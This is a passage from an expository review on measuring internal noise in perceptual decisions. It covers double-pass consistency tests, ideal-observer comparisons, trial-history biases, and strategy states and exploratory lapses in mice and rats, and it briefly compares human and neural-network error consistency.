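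*Intrinsic noise* calls the average "huge" because it implies that a person's answer depends more on unrelated processes in the brain than on what the experimenter shows. That holds for these experiments, but the experimenters had deliberately made the tasks hard. Neri's estimates were 0.8 to 0.9 for the simple bright targets most like those of Burgess and Colborne, so much of the gap between 0.75 and 1.35 reflects the choice of tasks. Neri later found that internal noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so any figure from the Gaussian formula is approximate.

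### Checking the estimates against other methods

If double-pass estimates measure internal noise, they should agree with estimates from other methods. *Individual differences in internal noise are consistent across two measurement techniques* (Vilidaite and Baker, 2017) compared the double-pass test with two alternatives, neither of which repeats a stimulus.

The *equivalent-noise* method adds more and more external noise and tracks the faintest target a person can detect. In the standard model,

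threshold = √(σext² + σint²) / β

where σext is the external noise, σint is the internal noise, and β measures how efficiently the person uses the stimulus. Weak external noise barely changes the threshold, because internal noise swamps it. Once the external noise is the larger of the two, the threshold climbs in proportion to it. The bend between the flat part and the climb gives the internal noise.

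This model assumes that doubling the contrast of a pattern doubles the response to it, but real visual responses level off at high contrast. The *gain-control* model allows for that:

response = *C*^*p* / (*Z* + *C*^*q*) + internal noise

*C* is the contrast, *p* and *q* set the shape of the curve, and *Z* controls how sensitive the system is to faint patterns. To fit this model, the experimenter shows two patches of stripes, one with slightly more contrast, and finds the smallest difference a person can detect at each starting contrast. Raising *Z* makes the task harder only when both patches are faint, whereas more noise makes it harder at every contrast, so the fit can separate a change in *Z* from a change in noise.

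Seven people completed all three experiments. The double-pass experiment had 21 combinations of target and external noise, each with 100 pairs of trials. Vilidaite and Baker fitted the models to the other two experiments and used them to predict each person's double-pass results. With accuracy and agreement expressed as proportions, the average error was 0.14 for the equivalent-noise model and 0.11 for the gain-control model. The difference is statistically reliable, but 0.11 is a sizable error because agreement ranges only from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

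Under the strongest external noise, people were less consistent than either model predicted. Baker, Meese and colleagues (2011), in *How much of noise masking derives from noise?*, had also found less consistency than the standard model predicted. Vilidaite and Baker suggest that people sometimes pressed the wrong button, favored one of the two intervals, or switched answers because they had picked the other one last time. These behaviors can lower consistency without any noise in vision. A double-pass test counts everything that changes the answer, while the other methods are meant to isolate the noise in one visual process, so the double-pass estimate should usually be higher.

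A follow-up with 40 people tested whether the methods at least rank individuals alike. People with a higher noise parameter in the gain-control model were less consistent in the double-pass test, with a correlation of −0.68. Consistency had no significant correlation with *Z* (−0.14), which suggests that consistency doesn't just measure how well people see faint patterns. The methods evidently measure something in common, though the correlation of −0.68 leaves about half of the variation between people unexplained. Jones, Moore and colleagues likewise found broad agreement among several measures of internal noise in hearing, in *Reduction of internal noise in auditory perceptual learning*.

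### Choosing the repeats

How many pairs an experiment needs depends on the question. Ten would usually be enough to tell the politicians apart, because the careless one would agree with himself on all ten less than 1% of the time. Measuring how careless he is takes far more pairs. If he matches on 62% of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for his agreement runs from about 52% to 71%, or noise ratios from 3.7 down to 0.8. With the same agreement on 1,000 pairs, the interval for the ratio would be about 1.1 to 1.6. Neri discarded about 11% of his estimates because they fell below 0.2 or above 5, where the method is unreliable, and the discarded ones tended to come from smaller experiments. In a much larger experiment, White and Burge (2024) had three observers judge depth in 10,000 unique trials, twice each.

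Showing many stimuli twice each gives a good estimate of overall consistency but little information about any one stimulus. Alvarez and Konkle calculate that if a person recognizes a particular image 75% of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 points would take about 300 showings.

The stimuli should fall close to the criterion. If someone asked whether approval was above or below 40%, both politicians would say "above" every time, and both would wrongly appear noise-free. The stimuli also have to differ in ways that affect the decision. If a person compares two identical blank screens over and over, only noise can drive the choice, so agreement will be 50% however large the noise is. In Vilidaite and Baker's experiment, consistency rose as they increased the external noise. The noise ratio therefore applies to an observer with a particular set of stimuli, and an analyst can't apply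 it to a different set without further assumptions.

A short gap between showings makes it more likely that the person will remember the stimulus or still be in the same mood, but a long gap gives them time to change the rule they use. Jones and colleagues found that internal noise in a pitch task fell over four sessions of practice, so a first pass in session one and a second in session four would compare the same person at rather different noise levels. Neri usually repeated the first 50 trials of a 100-trial block in shuffled order as the last 50, and the observers didn't notice. *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia*, a clinical study, repeated its 201 stimuli in batches of 67.

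Shuffling the order of the stimuli on the second pass affects what counts as noise. If the second pass keeps the original order, the influence of the previous trial, which Rahnev and Denison describe, can recur with the stimuli and look like an effect of the stimulus. Shuffling makes that influence look like noise. Neither choice is wrong, but an analyst comparing two studies should check which order was used in each.

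Memory can distort the results most. If the careless politician recognizes one pair of polls in five and repeats his earlier answer, his agreement rises from 62% to 69% and his estimated noise ratio drops from 1.33 to 0.87. The problem hardly arises in the classic experiments because they use static, which is almost impossible to remember. It is worse with photographs, and worse again with choices between products, where a shopper may remember picking the expensive jam and want to seem consistent. Researchers have nonetheless extended the method to word recognition, emotional faces and judgments of value. Filler items and longer delays reduce the problem, but perfect agreement in these tasks is still weaker evidence of a fixed rule than perfect agreement with static.

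### Comparing people with neural networks

Researchers who compare human vision with artificial neural networks have run into the same problem. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues asked whether people and networks misidentify the same images. Their measure, *error consistency*, is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each observer was right or wrong on each image. Errors were much more consistent among networks, and among people, than between people and networks. Even among people the consistency wasn't strong, with an average kappa of only 0.32 for two people viewing images reduced to their edges.

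A low kappa could mean that people see differently or that each person's answers are noisy, and showing each image only once can't separate these explanations. Alvarez and Konkle therefore repeated the edge experiment with 45 people, each of whom saw 80 images twice. The average kappa between a person's first and second responses was 0.54, compared with 0.31 between different people. The networks in these comparisons are deterministic, so they make the same mistakes every time, as Walter does, and their repeat score would be 1.

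The correlation between a person's two sets of right-or-wrong scores was 0.55. When two passes are equally noisy, their correlation equals the share of variance driven by the stimulus, so noise accounts for about 45% of the variance in single responses. Alvarez and Konkle square the correlation and attribute up to 69% to noise, but their own data support the lower figure. Single responses from two different people correlated at 0.33. If noise makes up 45% of the variance, averaging each person's two responses should raise that correlation to 0.33 / (0.55 + 0.45/2), or 0.43, which is what they found. If noise made up 69%, the result should have been about 0.50. Without any noise, the correlation would be 0.33 / 0.55, or 0.60. People therefore do differ in which images they find hard, though less than the raw scores suggest.

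Human noise also explains how a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested vision models on how people group the elements of a picture. The average kappa between two people was 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812, while the strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59 against people. In the polling example, two careless politicians who weight the same polls correctly but slip independently will agree with each other 62% of the time. A calculator that uses the correct weights will agree with each of them 70% of the time, because it makes no slips of its own. A model that scores above the human average may likewise just be free of noise.

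*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy, because it makes too few errors to compare. To account for sampling error, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for published comparisons. It concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that error consistency is too unstable to rank one model against another.

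Some newer measures try to recover the decision variable underlying the right-or-wrong score. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) estimates the correlation between two observers' decision variables, treating the observers much as a double-pass test treats two showings. A network's decision variable can be computed directly from its internal activity. Alvarez and Konkle instead measure how far a network's score for the correct category exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. They correlate these margins with the share of people who got each image right, which averages out much of the individual noise. Under this measure, agreement between groups of people rose sharply, but agreement between people and networks rose only a little, so the gap grew. However, averaging over people also removes any fixed mistake peculiar to one person.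 To find those mistakes, a researcher has to show the same person the same image many times.

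## Experiments that split errors into repeatable and unrepeatable parts

Showing a stimulus twice reveals how noisy an observer is. To find out how much of the observer's error is noise, an analyst also has to know how the best rule would have responded to the same stimulus. Drugowitsch and colleagues located the source of people's errors with a card task, for which a computer can work out the best answer to any sequence of cards. In a third experiment, they also repeated every sequence without telling the participants.

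### How noise builds up over a sequence of cards

Each card shows a striped pattern, and each deck contains a wide spread of tilts around an average. In the version with two decks, the pink deck averages 45 degrees to one side of vertical and the blue deck 45 degrees to the other. Either deck can produce any tilt, so a single card never settles the matter. A card's evidence for pink is the logarithm of how many times likelier it was to come from the pink deck than from the blue one:

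evidence = 2κ cos(2(θ − μ))

Here θ is the card's tilt, μ is the pink deck's average tilt, and κ measures how tightly each deck's tilts cluster around their average. In this version κ = 0.5, so a card at the pink average scores 1, a vertical or horizontal card scores 0, and a card at the blue average scores −1. The best rule adds up the scores and answers "pink" if the total is above zero.

Noise can enter this calculation in three places, and the number of cards, *T*, affects each kind differently:

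| Where noise enters | What it disturbs | Variance it adds after *T* cards |
|---|---|---|
| The senses | The perceived tilt of each card | Grows roughly in proportion to *T* |
| Inference | Each card's score, or each addition to the running total | Grows in proportion to *T*, or to *T* − 1 |
| The final choice | The finished total | Stays the same |

The steady growth in people's variability showed that the final choice wasn't the main source, but either misjudged tilts or noise in inference could explain that growth. Drugowitsch and colleagues separated the two partly by using the shape of the cosine. It is flat near a deck's average, so misjudging the tilt of a card there barely changes its score. It is steep for cards near vertical, where the same misjudgment changes the score much more. In their model, noise in inference disturbs every card's score equally. A version with three decks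 also helped, because a misjudged tilt shifts the scores for all three decks together, while the inference noise in the model affects each deck independently.

In the first experiment, as in the second, a model that attributed all the variability to the senses required implausibly high orientation thresholds. The estimated threshold also rose from 19.0 degrees with two decks to 23.4 degrees with three, though adding a deck shouldn't make orientation harder to see. For the first and second experiments, the full model attributed 89% and 96% of the variability to inference, 5.8% and 1.1% to the senses, and 5.5% and 3.2% to the final choice. In simulations of each source alone, errors of inference made 13% of choices in the first experiment and 16% in the second differ from the best rule's, compared with 2% for the senses and 3% for the final choice.

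Some wrong beliefs cannot be detected from answers in this task. Someone who thinks the decks cluster twice as tightly as they do will double every score. Doubling never changes the sign of a total, so this person will give the same answers as the best rule. If the person is also noisy, the false belief will only change the analyst's estimate of the size of the noise.

### Repeating the sequences in secret

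Twenty new people took part in the third experiment, and the analysis covers the 18 who completed both sessions. The sequences had 4, 8 or 12 cards. Each sequence appeared once in its original form, once as an exact repeat and three times in altered versions. Paired sequences were on average about 72 trials, or seven minutes, apart, and nobody reported noticing any repetition.

The analysis treats the observer's total on each showing as the sum of three parts:

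total₁ = *S* + *B* + *N*₁ and total₂ = *S* + *B* + *N*₂

*S* is the correct total. *B* is the deterministic bias, which recurs with the sequence, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are fresh draws of noise. The result is the repeatable share of the error:

repeatable share = σ*B*² / (σ*B*² + σ*N*²)

The correlation in the usual double-pass analysis reflects everything in the response that the stimulus determines, including the correct part, which the repeatable share of error leaves out. The careless politician's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, but the repeatable share of his error is zero, because he weights the polls correctly and all his mistakes are slips. The misinformed politician's repeatable share is 1.

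Agreement between showings depends only moderately on this share. Across many sequences whose correct totals favor pink by exactly one standard deviation of an observer's error, the observer will answer "pink" 84% of the time, whatever the error consists of. If all of the error is noise, the answers to the two showings will agree 73% of the time. If a third of it recurs, they will agree 78% of the time, and if all of it recurs, they will always agree. An experiment therefore needs many pairs to estimate the share well. Drugowitsch and colleagues tested their method on simulated participants with known shares, and it recovered those shares accurately, especially when they were similar to the ones found in people.

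People's choices were more consistent than noise alone would produce but less consistent than a fixed rule would produce, so neither could explain all their errors. Deterministic biases accounted for 33% of the departure from the best rule with two decks and 37% with three. These figures include a slight tendency to choose whichever deck had been correct on the previous trial. This tendency doesn't recur when the sequence is repeated, but the analysis counts it as bias because a model can predict it. It made up only 7% of the bias with two decks and 1% with three.

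About two-thirds of the departure was therefore unrepeatable. Noise in the senses and the final choice contributed less than a tenth of the total, so most of the unrepeatable part came from inference. As Beck and colleagues had argued for tasks like this one, suboptimal inference dominated, but most of it behaved like noise. With two decks, people lost about 29% of the information in each card to noise. That was a small amount, since a card carried only about 0.085 bits on average and 1 bit would reveal the deck.

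Adding a third deck increased the noise and bias in people's inferences by about the same proportion. The difference between 33% and 37% could easily have arisen by chance.

### Shuffling and mirroring the cards

Exact repeats measure only the combined size of all the stable biases, while the altered repeats help to identify them. Drugowitsch and colleagues altered each sequence without changing the correct total, so an observer with no bias would be as consistent across altered repeats as across exact ones. Any extra disagreement across the altered repeats suggests that the observer's rule responds to something it should ignore.

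One alteration was to shuffle the cards. Suppose four cards score 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.8. They add up to 0.2, so the best answer is "pink". Suppose also that an observer lets earlier evidence fade, multiplying the running total by 0.8 before adding each new card. This observer ends up at −0.37 and answers "blue". If the same cards come in the reverse order, the total is 0.67 and the answer is "pink". Neither answer involves noise, so the observer would give the same answer each time if either sequence were repeated exactly.

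The other alteration mirrored each tilt around its deck's average, so a card 10 degrees to one side of the average became a card 10 degrees to the other side. The cosine is symmetrical, so the score stays the same, but an observer who sees every pattern as rotated slightly clockwise will score the two cards differently. Mirroring doesn't expose every error about tilt. In the version with two decks, the averages lie midway between vertical and horizontal, so an observer whose perception is pulled equally toward both would still give a card and its mirror image the same score.

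Both alterations made people less consistent, and the evidence was much stronger for shuffling. People gave too much weight to recent cards and to cards close to vertical or horizontal. A model with both biases explained 72% of the deterministic bias with two decks and 46% with three. The rest is unidentified, but Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that it might include the effect of comparing each card with the one before.

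### Checking that the biases are stable

This method counts a bias as deterministic only if it stays the same between the two showings. If someone overweights recent cards at the start of a session and early cards at the end, their responses to the two showings will differ, and the analysis will count the difference as noise. The two-thirds figure therefore depends on the assumption that people's biases didn't change much over the session.

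Drugowitsch and colleagues used several checks for changes in people's behavior across trials. Accuracy was about the same in the first and second halves of the trials, and so were the weights people gave to different tilts and positions. Those weights didn't differ significantly between trials that followed right answers and trials that followed wrong ones. A drifting bias should make closely spaced repeats agree more than widely spaced ones, but agreement didn't depend on spacing, and neither did the estimated share of deterministic bias.

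These checks make it unlikely that slow drift explains the result, but they are less informative about rapid changes. The middle half of the pairs were roughly 3 to 12 minutes apart, so a bias that changed every few trials would have changed by the time most sequences reappeared. Close and distant pairs would then agree equally often.

### Comparing efficiency with consistency

Even the best possible observer will make mistakes when judging how fast something is moving, because two objects moving at the same speed can cast very different images on the human eye. An analyst therefore has to separate these unavoidable errors from those caused by noise or a wrong rule.

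Chin and Burge did this in *Predicting the Partition of Behavioral Variability in Speed Perception with Naturalistic Stimuli* with three observers, including themselves. On each trial, an observer watched two quarter-second movies and said which one moved faster. The movies showed small patches of natural photographs drifting left or right. Each observer completed 3,500 different trials, then repeated them all.

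For comparison, Chin and Burge built an ideal observer, a computer model that makes the best possible estimate of speed from the same movies. It includes the blur of a human eye, the slow response of human photoreceptors and a little noise at the input. A separate experiment, in which people looked for faint stripes in visual static, set an upper limit on that noise. The model then applies eight filters, chosen to extract the most useful information about speed, and combines their outputs optimally.

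The comparison uses two numbers. One is efficiency:

efficiency = variance of the ideal observer's estimates / variance of the person's estimates

Chin and Burge couldn't observe a person's speed estimates directly, so they calculated efficiency from how well the person and the model told different speeds apart. Their other measure was the double-pass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that comes from the stimulus.

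If people use the best rule and then add noise, as the careless politician does, ρ will equal efficiency. (The input noise is small enough to ignore here.) If they use a wrong rule, as the misinformed politician does, the stimulus will change their estimates more than it should, and ρ will be higher than efficiency.

The three observers had efficiencies of 0.43, 0.41 and 0.17, and correlations of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.18. Each observer's two values are so close that internal noise could account for almost the whole gap between their performance and the ideal observer's, even for the third, who was much less precise than the others.

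To see how far a rule could be from ideal and still produce this match, Chin and Burge added a fixed random pattern to each of the ideal observer's filters. This increased the variance due to the stimulus by a factor of 1/*c*², where *c* is the correlation between the altered and the ideal filters. With a correlation of 0.5, ρ would be four times the efficiency. In people, ρ was only about 5% higher than efficiency, which implies filters that correlate at 0.97 with the ideal ones. If the eye adds no noise at the input, the excess rises to 15% and the correlation falls to 0.92. Chin and Burge conclude that fixed suboptimal computations explain at most 15% of people's inefficiency.

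This is good evidence against badly chosen filters, though it doesn't rule out every wrong rule. A rule that greatly amplified noise from the eye would look like a good rule followed by noise. Chin and Burge acknowledge this but consider such a rule very unlikely given what is known about early vision. The task also hides some errors. Someone who sees every speed as 20% too slow will still pick the faster movie, because the mistake affects both movies equally. People also tend to see low-contrast patterns as moving more slowly than they are, but all these movies had the same contrast, so that bias couldn't affect the answers.

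A follow-up experiment replaced the natural movies with simple drifting stripes, which vary less from one trial to the next. People should therefore judge the stripes' speeds more precisely but agree with themselves less, and both predictions held. Chin and Burge had expected ρ to fall to zero, but it stayed above zero for all three observers. They ruled out the usual effects of trial order and couldn't otherwise explain the result.

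### Splitting the repeatable part further

The repeatable part of someone's answers can have several causes. White and Burge (2024), in *Sources of uncertainty in human stereo-depth perception in natural images and scenes*, separated two of them in a depth task. People see depth partly by comparing the slightly different images in their two eyes. Three observers, again including both authors, looked at pairs of small patches from natural scenes and judged which patch was farther away.

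The observers could be misled by a patch's pattern of light and dark or by variation in depth within the patch, as when a leaf sticks out in front of a wall. White and Burge ran one double-pass experiment with natural patches and another with flattened copies. To flatten a patch, they showed one eye's image to both eyes, which removed the variation in depth but kept the pattern of light and dark. Every observer judged 10,000 trials twice, half of them in each experiment.

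If *L* is the effect of the light pattern on the decision variable and *B* is the effect of depth variation, the two experiments give

flattened: *D* = *L* + noise

natural: *D* = *L* + *B* + noise

The five unknowns are the variance of *L*, the variance of *B*, their covariance, and the amount of noise in each experiment. Each experiment supplies two measurements, a threshold and a double-pass correlation. The fifth measurement comes from matching trials across the experiments, since a flattened patch and its natural original share the same light pattern. With these five measurements, White and Burge could solve for all five unknowns.

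They found that light patterns and depth variation had largely separate effects. As the patches became more natural, the stimulus accounted for more of the limit on performance and internal noise accounted for less. The three observers also tended to make the same mistakes on the same patches, particularly when the stimuli varied most.

The three observers' shared mistakes could come from a wrong rule they have in common or from unavoidable ambiguity in the patches. Some patches are misleading, and even an ideal observer would get them wrong every time. To tell which explanation is right, an analyst would need to compare the observers' responses with those of an ideal observer on the same patches.

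### Ruling out a theory of random choice

Researchers can also use consistency to test a specific theory about where noise comes from. In *posterior probability matching*, an observer who thinks there is a 70% chance of a bump answers "bump" 70% of the time. Always choosing the likelier answer would be right more often, but researchers have used matching to model both perception and reasoning. Matching is a softmax choice rule with β = 1, where each option's value is the log of its posterior probability.

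The theory predicts that a matcher with accurate probabilities will agree with itself exactly as often as it is right. Suppose the chance of a bump really is 70%, and the observer answers "bump" 70% of the time. It will be right when it answers "bump" and there is a bump (0.7 × 0.7) or answers "dent" and there is a dent (0.3 × 0.3), which comes to 58%. The chance of giving the same answer twice is also 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, and the two are equal for any other probability. If noise also disturbs the evidence from one showing to the next, agreement will be lower than accuracy, so under this theory agreement can never be higher than accuracy.

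On hard tasks, people can easily exceed this limit. Someone with the average noise ratio in Neri's survey, 1.35, who gets only 55% of answers right should still give the same answer both times on about 62% of trials, because misleading stimuli have the same effect each time. In *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, Murray and colleagues (2015) tested the theory with double-pass experiments and found that practiced observers were more consistent than matching allows.

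The observers were also too efficient to be matching. When the likelier answer is right 60% of the time, a matcher is right only 52% of the time, so matching loses most of the available advantage. Murray and colleagues found that people can do better than any matcher. Their results count against matching in trained observers but leave open whether beginners do it.

The card task provides separate evidence against it, because matching puts all its randomness in the final choice.

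### Why the tasks give different splits

Percentages from these studies are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. The correlation of 0.45 for the first observer in the speed task is a share of all the variance in that person's estimates, including variance the ideal observer would also have, whereas the 33% in the card task is a share of the departure from the best rule.

The speed results can be put on the same scale as the card results. If the variance of the first observer's estimates is 1, the ideal observer's variance is 0.43 and the part due to the stimulus is 0.45. The first observer's excess variance is therefore 0.57, of which only 0.02, about 4%, recurs. The same calculation gives about 3% and 1% for the other two observers. These figures are rough because they depend on small differences between estimates, but they are far below 33%.

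In both tasks, most of the shortfall was unrepeatable. Chin and Burge list the card study among those that attribute the shortfall to suboptimal computations, which is fair only if noisy inference counts as a suboptimal computation. The actual disagreement between the studies is about the size of the repeatable part, which was a third of the shortfall in one task and close to zero in the other.

Chin and Burge suggest that people come closer to the best rule on tasks that mattered during human evolution. Judging speed helps an animal survive, while guessing which deck a series of striped cards came from doesn't. They say they can't give a definitive answer.

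Other differences between the tasks could have made the repeatable part smaller in the speed task, even if evolution played no role. Up to 16 cards appeared over about five seconds, which gave people time to forget early ones or overweight late ones, while each movie lasted a quarter of a second. The speed observers had practiced until they stopped improving, whereas the card players were volunteers who did two 50-minute sessions. The speed task also concealed some biases by design, as with contrast. A fair test would give equally practiced people natural and artificial versions of the same task.

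Comparisons of this kind would be easier if more studies repeated their stimuli. Wyart, who helped lead the card study, argues in his commentary on Rahnev and Denison that researchers rarely measure decision consistency and should do so more often. He points out that departures from any proposed model, not only from the best rule, can be split into predictable and unpredictable parts.

Consistency is useful in this way because it limits how well any model can do. If someone answers "yes" to a particular stimulus 90% of the time, the best prediction is "yes", which will be right 90% of the time. Two showings of that stimulus will agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. More generally, if a person's answers agree on a fraction *A* of repeated stimuli, a model that sees only the stimulus can predict at most

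(1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

of the person's single answers. Suppose a model predicts 70% of choices. If people agree with themselves 82% of the time, the ceiling is somewhere between 82% and 90%, so the model is missing a good deal of structure. If they agree only 60% of the time, the ceiling is at most 72%, and the model has almost nothing left to explain.

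## What inconsistent answers do not prove

When someone gives two different answers to the same stimulus, something must have changed in between. This doesn't prove that the person has a sound rule and sometimes slips, because a wrong rule can also make answers less consistent, and the apparent slips may follow a pattern that the analyst didn't record.

### A wrong rule can amplify noise

The misinformed politician was perfectly consistent because the analyst could repeat her evidence, the two polls, exactly. An analyst can't repeat evidence that varies inside the observer's own head. Suppose someone has to point to a ringing phone in a dim room, using both sight and hearing. The phone, the light and the sound stay the same every time, but the person's senses are noisy. The position estimated by sight has a variance of 1 square degree, and the position estimated by hearing has a variance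 of 9. The best weights are 0.9 for sight and 0.1 for hearing, the same as for the polls. The variance of the pointing is then

best weights: 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9

equal weights: 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5

If the person trusts both senses equally, the whole variance of 2.5 counts as internal noise in a double-pass test, because nothing outside the person varies. Yet learning the right weights would remove 64% of that variance without making either sense less noisy. The mismatched filter that amplified noise in the pixels is an extreme case of the same problem.

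The shares of the blame therefore depend on which fault the analyst imagines removing first:

| | Best weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy senses | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Noiseless senses | 0 | 0 |

Removing the noise first reduces the variance from 2.5 to zero, leaving none to attribute to the weights. Correcting the weights first removes 64% of the variance, leaving 36% to attribute to the noise. Neither split is the true one, just as no fixed share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The 64% is the relevant figure for a teacher who can change the person's weights but not their ears.

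An analyst can find the wrong weights by testing each sense alone. If their variances are 1 and 9, the best combination would have a variance of 0.9, so a measured variance of 2.5 shows that the person is combining the senses badly. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues made this comparison in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021) with 17 rats, which judged whether flashes, clicks or both together came faster than 12.5 times a second. The rats' precision with both senses matched the best possible combination, but only when the analysis allowed the rate of *lapses* (errors on even the easiest trials) to differ between conditions. When lapses were left out of the analysis, the rats seemed to do better than the best possible observer.

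Testing each sense alone won't reveal a bad filter within one sense, because the filter will already have increased the noise measured for that sense. Such a filter may affect monkeys that follow a moving dot with their eyes. Their gaze varies even when the dot repeats its path exactly, and Osborne and colleagues attributed 92% of this variation to errors in the monkeys' estimates of the dot's speed, direction and timing. Beck and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' motion-sensitive neurons are better suited to natural images than to dots, so they process dots badly. This is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that vision is noisier than the control of eye movements, and repeating the same dot motion can't show which is correct.

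### Rules that carry over from earlier trials

An observer's rule may also use information from earlier trials. Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, show how this can produce errors that look like lapses of attention. In their model, an animal adds up evidence until the total reaches one of two bounds, and the bound it reaches determines its choice. The probability of choosing "right" is

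P(right) = (1 − exp(−2μ(*B* + *I*)/σ²)) / (1 − exp(−4μ*B*/σ²))

Here μ is the average strength of the evidence for "right", σ² measures the noise in adding it up, and *B* is the distance from the midpoint to each bound. The starting point, *I*, depends on a running tally of recent choices and rewards, in which older trials count for less.

Suppose the evidence favors "right" strongly enough that 2μ*B*/σ² = 3. An animal that starts at the midpoint will choose "right" 95% of the time. If its recent history has pushed the starting point four-fifths of the way toward the left bound, that falls to 45%. An equal push toward the right bound raises it to almost 100%. An analyst who pools equal numbers of left-pushed and right-pushed trials will see 73% correct on an easy stimulus and may wrongly conclude that the animal often stops paying attention. Doubling the strength of the evidence would raise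 the 45% to 70%, but it would not improve the accuracy of an animal that was ignoring the stimulus.

Carrying over a tally makes sense if the better side keeps changing. It didn't change in this task, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the tally as a mistaken belief about the world. Under this interpretation, the animal is a misspecified observer whose fixed rule gives different answers to the same stimulus.

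They tested the model on 152 rats that heard clicks from both sides and had to choose the side with more. The rats averaged about 37,500 trials each. For 147 of them, the model with a shifting starting point fit better than one without it, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Reaction times from six other rats also supported the model. These rats made errors faster than correct choices, as expected if many errors begin close to the wrong bound. But on average only 17% of the lapses varied with trial history, and the fitted model still included some truly random lapses, so history explains part of what looked like inattention but probably not most of it.

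*Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* found instead that, in several common perceptual tasks, past choices mainly affect how evidence accumulates during the next decision rather than where the total starts.

People's answers can depend on past events even when they don't falsely believe that the world is changing. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira (2024) asked people to guess which of two rods lightning would strike next. The odds stayed fixed throughout each block, and people watched 200 strikes before making 200 guesses. They still leaned toward the rod that lightning had just struck. A belief that the odds keep changing would explain this, but so would a brain that lets old evidence fade because maintaining precise beliefs takes effort. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues favor the second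 explanation, partly because their model also reproduces a tendency to guess against the rod struck further back.

People's answers depend on their earlier ones even when they try to be random. Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016), in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, analyzed sequences from 30 people who each tried to produce 1,000 random heads and tails. A model fitted separately to each person's earlier choices was wrong about the next one 39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single model for everyone was wrong 46% of the time, because some people switched too often and others repeated themselves too often, so pooling their data hid much of the pattern.

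An analyst can check for carry-over by grouping the repeated stimuli by what came before them. If answers agree more often when the preceding stimulus, choice and reward also match, some of the apparent noise comes from history. Repeating a whole run of stimuli in the original order only partly solves the problem, because one different answer early in the run can change the history for the rest.

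### Strategies that come and go

Some changes last much longer than one trial. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped patch was on the left or right of a screen. The standard model of lapses assumes that an animal in effect flips a biased coin on each trial to decide whether to use the stimulus. Ashwood and colleagues instead fitted a *hidden Markov model*. In this model, the animal is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own rule for choosing, and its chance of changing state depends only on its current state.

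Three states described the mice's behavior well. In the engaged state they relied on the stimulus, and in the two biased states they favored the left or the right. One mouse was 90% accurate when engaged and about 60% accurate in each biased state. It had a 94% to 98% chance of staying in the same state from one trial to the next, so each state lasted between 17 and 50 trials on average. It changed state at least once in about 71% of its 90-trial sessions.

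The usual plot of choices against stimulus strength can't reveal these states. Ashwood and colleagues constructed a three-state example whose plot was indistinguishable from the coin-flipping model's. To tell the two models apart, they tested how well each predicted choices that they hadn't used to fit it. The three-state model did better for all 37 mice, although its average accuracy was only 2.8% higher.

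The time between repeats can also separate the two kinds of lapse. Imagine a simpler mouse that is engaged on 70% of trials, when it always answers correctly, and turns the wheel left on the other 30% regardless of what it sees. If the analyst shows it the same right-side patch twice, far apart, its answers will agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. A mouse that flips a coin on each trial and lapses to the left 30% of the time will have the same score. But suppose the first mouse's states fade slowly, so that the correlation between its states on two trials *n* apart is 0.95ⁿ. Then

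agreement = 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.95ⁿ

The mouse whose answers drift will give the same answer 98% of the time on consecutive trials, 83% at a gap of ten trials and 58% at a gap of a hundred. The coin-flipping mouse will give the same answer 58% of the time at every gap. In the card task of Drugowitsch and colleagues, the gap between trials made no difference to how often answers agreed.

A state that can't be identified from an animal's choices may be detectable in other measurements. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* studied mice on a running wheel, in conditions that let them range from drowsy to highly aroused. Movements unrelated to the task helped to predict how the mice made decisions, so an analyst who films a mouse may be able to explain some of its inconsistency. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary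 sensory decision-making* describes work in which mice relied on different neural circuits in different states, which makes it less likely that the states are just a convenient way to fit the choices.

### Lapses that serve a purpose

An animal may also choose the option that looks worse in order to learn more about it. Pisupati and colleagues argue that many of their rats' lapses were this kind of exploration. The rats lapsed on about 6% of trials with both flashes and clicks, compared with 17% for flashes alone and 21% for clicks alone. Lapses caused by clumsiness should have been equally common in all three conditions.

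Inattention might explain the difference if lights and sounds together are harder to ignore. To test this, Pisupati and colleagues added trials with both in which the flashes always came at 12 per second. That rate is so close to the 12.5 boundary that the flashes gave little help, though they were just as noticeable. The rats lapsed more on these trials than on ordinary trials with both lights and sounds, as expected if they explored more when they were less certain.

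Changing the rewards provided a more specific test. If a rat explores according to the softmax choice rule, a larger reward for the correct action should make it explore the alternative less. For example, if a rat lapses on 10% of easy high-rate trials when the correct port gives 24 microliters of water, its odds of a correct choice, exp(β × reward), are 9 to 1. Increasing the reward to 36 microliters would raise the odds to 9^1.5, or 27 to 1, and cut lapses to about 4%. Decreasing it to 16 microliters would raise lapses to about 19%.

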